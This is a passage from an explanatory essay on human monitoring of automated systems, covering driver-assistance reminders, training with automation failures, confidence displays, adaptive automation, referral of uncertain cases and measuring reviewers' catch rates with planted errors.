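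Drivers learn to respond to warnings. Later in 2024 the institute described 14 people who had each used Tesla's Autopilot for about a month. They learned to respond quickly to the first reminder, so fewer reminders escalated. But a tug on the wheel was enough to clear a reminder, and the institute wanted better safeguards to ensure that drivers who responded faster were also paying more attention. Tesla had strengthened Autopilot's reminders in December 2023, in a recall of about two million US cars. Four months later, after crashes in cars that already had the change, the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate.

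On Volvo's test track, some drivers watched an obstacle and still hit it because they expected the car to brake. Even a good driver-monitoring camera would miss this problem, because the drivers were looking at the road. Driver monitoring is therefore a reasonable defence against phone use and sleep, but it does little about drivers who trust the car too much.

### Getting people to check

One way to correct misplaced trust is to let people experience the machine's failures during training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training, and the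 experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had overlooked.

The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% (about 8 of 10) failed to notice that fault before a reading went far out of range, compared with 18% (about 2 of 11) of those who had experienced misses in training. The groups were small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

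When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the groups did about equally well, at 22% and 18%. The warned group had apparently learned from one real failure what the other group had learned in training, where failures had no consequences.

The students learned only about the kind of failure they had met. On the last fault, the aid announced the problem but diagnosed it wrongly, and 74% of all participants ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of these participants had not checked every reading needed to test the diagnosis, but a fifth had checked them all and still followed the advice. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the reverse arrangement, in which wrong diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them check more while the aid was silent. A training course therefore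 needs an example of each type of failure that the organisation expects people to catch.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that practice does not remove complacency. Feedback or the pressure of other tasks could explain the difference. Participants in the 1993 cockpit experiment got no sign when they missed a fault. The life-support students also took the test on the same day as the training, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last through six months of reliable automation.

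A machine can also help by displaying its confidence level for each answer, so that people know where to check more carefully. The evidence is mixed. Bartlett and McCarley's participants made little use of this information, but Tove Helldin and colleagues got a more encouraging result in a driving simulator in 2013. Drivers who could see the automated car's level of confidence in its own ability took control faster when they had to, and they also spent more time looking away from the road.

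That is a sensible way to divide attention if the display is dependable, but it is dangerous if the machine is ever wrong without indicating any uncertainty, as the autopilot of the *Royal Majesty* was. Before relying on such a display, an organisation should find out what share of the machine's errors occur when its displayed confidence is high, because the display will direct people's attention away from those errors.

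Other designs make people think before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in 2021 with 199 people who had to choose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. A simulated AI gave suggestions, some of them wrong. One design made people choose before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when a suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, though they still followed some.

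The designs that most reduced overreliance were also the ones people liked least. They helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so the reviewers who most need them may benefit least. They also take time. If committing to an answer adds 30 seconds to each of 200 cases a day, the reviewer loses 100 minutes a day. A reviewer who has committed to a wrong answer may also defend it when the machine is right.

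For work by AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking users to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or to answer a question such as what assumption their approval rests on. They did not test these proposals. Writing a complete answer first would often mean doing the agent's job, but the user could write down one test that the finished work must pass. In the coding experiment, a test with an equal charge and refund would have exposed a silent defect.

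### Keeping awareness and skill

People who control a process notice changes that people who only watch it miss, which suggests giving operators back control from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with the familiar set of cockpit tasks over three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine gauges from the automation for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did. Once the gauges were automated again, both groups detected more of the automation's failures than people who had never taken over.

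Returning tasks to manual control for a time is called adaptive automation when the system reassigns them according to the situation or how the person is doing. It appeals because people practise and refresh their knowledge of the process while keeping most of the machine's benefit. The experiment followed people for less than an hour after the manual period, so it doesn't show how often they would need another.

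Frequent switching between manual and automated control seems to do little harm in itself. In the first experiment of their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate between ten minutes of manual work and ten minutes with one task automated. The automation improved their performance on the remaining tasks, though practice reduced the benefit, and they did no worse when the automated task returned to them. With only six people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in performance. The researchers also warned that every change of control gives the operator something more to monitor, and an operator who loses track of whether a task is manual or automated has a new kind of mode confusion.

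Periods of manual control can also make the work worse. If a person makes five times as many errors per minute as the machine, ten minutes of manual control in every 90 would raise the total number of errors by 44%. These periods are worthwhile only if the person later catches enough serious failures to make up for the added errors, or if the manual work takes place in a simulator or at a quiet time.

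Scheduled practice has the same purpose over months and years. Casner's study of Boeing 747 pilots found that their handling of the aircraft had stayed mostly sound, but their navigation without the computer had not. This suggests that having pilots work out their position and plan the next step without the computer would do more good than only having them switch off the autopilot on clear days. The exercises would also have to vary, because pilots in that study who already practised with puzzling readings did no better. Research has not established how much practice is enough.

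### Changing the job

All these measures are meant to make people better at monitoring machines. Having the machine monitor instead, as in automatic emergency braking, avoids the vigilance decrement because an automatic system's performance doesn't decline over a long watch. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared the crash records of cars with and without these systems. Collision warnings alone reduced the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle in front by 27%, and warnings combined with automatic braking reduced it by 50%. The extra reduction probably came from cases where drivers reacted too late or not at all.

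There is no comparable evidence that Level 2 automation prevents crashes, so it currently looks better for the person to drive and the car to monitor than the reverse. A machine is the better monitor when it can recognise the danger from reliable measurements, must respond faster than a person could, and does little harm if it intervenes by mistake. Uber's test car in Tempe did not meet the last condition, so its engineers had delayed its braking.

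Designers can also make a machine fail safely without human help. If a lift's cable breaks, for example, the lift grips its rails without anyone having to notice. This is better than a human monitor if a safe state exists and the machine can detect when it needs to enter that state and do so by itself. An aircraft has no such state in mid-air. A car can usually stop, but stopping is not always safe. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

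When people review a machine's decisions case by case, they can concentrate on the cases where they are likely to improve the result. Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases, gets 100 wrong, and marks 500 as uncertain, including 60 of the errors. About one in eight of the marked cases is then an error. If a reviewer checks only those 500, corrects 80% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct results, about 56 of the 10,000 results will be wrong. To do as well, a person who reviewed all 10,000 cases and wrongly changed 0.1% of the correct results would have to correct about 54% of the errors. That person would have 20 times as many cases to review, and only one in 100 would be an error.

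These figures are invented, but the Swedish screening trial followed a similar principle when it gave the riskiest mammograms two readers. Referral is better than reviewing everything when most of the machine's errors are in cases it marks as uncertain, and when people are more accurate than the machine on those cases. In this example, referral misses the 40 errors outside the uncertain group. An organisation should still examine a random sample of the unreferred cases, because otherwise it won't know how many such errors there are.

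Some actions need less checking because people can undo them. An agent can edit a copy of a file, move a file to a recycling folder instead of deleting it, or hold a payment until the evening. If 1% of an agent's edits are wrong and restoring a file takes 20 minutes, fixing mistakes takes an average of 0.2 minutes per edit, which is less time than anyone would need to read each edit properly. This calculation holds only if the user discovers the mistake while the old version still exists and before anybody has relied on the new one. Even if the sender can delete an email that reveals a secret, someone may already have read it, so somebody still has to check the email before it goes out.

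An organisation can also ask people to study the system's behaviour over days or weeks and get it redesigned or retrained, instead of correcting single outputs as they appear. Gaube and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of oversight. The slower kind suits faults that are invisible in a single case, such as a program that rejects one group of applicants too often. It is better than watching every output if the organisation can tolerate the harm done before the pattern becomes clear, so it is unsuitable where a single mistake can kill someone.

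The most drastic step is to remove the monitoring role, either by giving the work back to people or by letting the machine do it alone. Few researchers recommend this. However, Cabrall and colleagues found that about half of the influential studies they surveyed advised a milder version, such as automating for less time or in fewer situations. Removing the role is right when the monitor causes more harm than they prevent, or when their presence is mainly an excuse for leaving out better protection.

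Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, warn against judging people only by their errors. They call the variability of human performance "an indispensable asset" because actual work always differs from what designers imagined, and people keep the system running by filling the gap. In their view, engineers instead treat this variability as a defect to remove by training, procedures, design or automation. One of their examples of people filling the gap is a study by Richard Cook and David Woods of an operating theatre that received a new computerised monitor for heart surgery. Before every operation, the staff made a long series of adjustments so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure, and they came to regard the result as the normal screen.

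The argument is right that the evidence is biased, because accident reports record what people got wrong and seldom what they put right. An organisation that removed the staff from that operating theatre would discover how much they had been correcting only after the corrections stopped. But the argument relies on examples and doesn't compare how often human variability prevents harm with how often it causes it. The theatre staff were also working with the equipment throughout, so their case supports keeping people who take part in the work and know how it fits together much more than it supports posting someone in front of a machine to wait for a fault.

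Adaptation also depends on knowledge. Hollnagel and Dekker point out that pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know about the software that pushed the nose down in two fatal accidents, so they had little chance to adapt. The case for replacing people is strongest where designers can list nearly everything that might happen, as they can for a lift. They can't do that for a public road or a hospital ward, so somebody there needs the authority, time and understanding to improvise.

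### Measuring how many errors a monitor catches

An organisation can measure how well human monitoring works by planting known errors and counting how many the person catches. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries, and suggest that a missed one could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. The organisation needs to record every planted error so that it can remove the missed ones before they do harm.

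If the monitor catches k of n planted errors, the estimated catch rate is p = k/n. A small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty, which a 95% confidence interval expresses. A common formula for it is Wilson's, with z = 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The table applies it to monitors who catch 80% of the planted errors.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the true catch rate |
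|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |

With 50 planted errors, a manager can rule out a catch rate of 50%, but can't tell a monitor who misses one error in three from one who misses one in nine. Planting that many takes about a year at one a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, the organisation needs about 290 planted errors before the change and 290 after it. It can collect these sooner by combining a whole team's results, though this measures the arrangement and not any one person. Results from the same few people are not fully independent, so the true uncertainty will be somewhat greater than the formula gives.

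The catch rate also helps to estimate how many real errors the monitors miss. Suppose they caught 40 of the 50 planted errors and found 24 real ones in the same period. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 24/0.8 = 30 real errors, and the monitors missed about six. The catch rate's interval of 67% to 89% gives a range of about three to twelve missed errors, which would be wider if it also allowed for chance variation in the 24.

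The weakest part of the method is the assumption that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. People who plant errors tend to think of obvious ones, and the coding experiment showed how much success depends on the choice of defect. Planting copies of errors that the machine made and someone later discovered is safer, but it leaves out the kinds that nobody has discovered.

Planted errors also change the monitoring they are meant to measure. If one case in 1,000 contains a real error and the organisation plants errors in 20 more, about 95% of the errors a monitor sees are tests. This will make the monitor more alert, so the measured detection rate doesn't apply to the same job without tests. A monitor who finds a real error may also assume it is another test and respond without urgency. Planting fewer errors reduces both effects, but collecting a useful sample then takes longer.

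The organisation should also record how often monitors change correct results, because a monitor could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. Other measures are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, which might mean attention is failing or the agent has improved. They also warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. If missing a test can reduce their pay, staff have a reason to learn to recognise the tests and warn one another when they appear.
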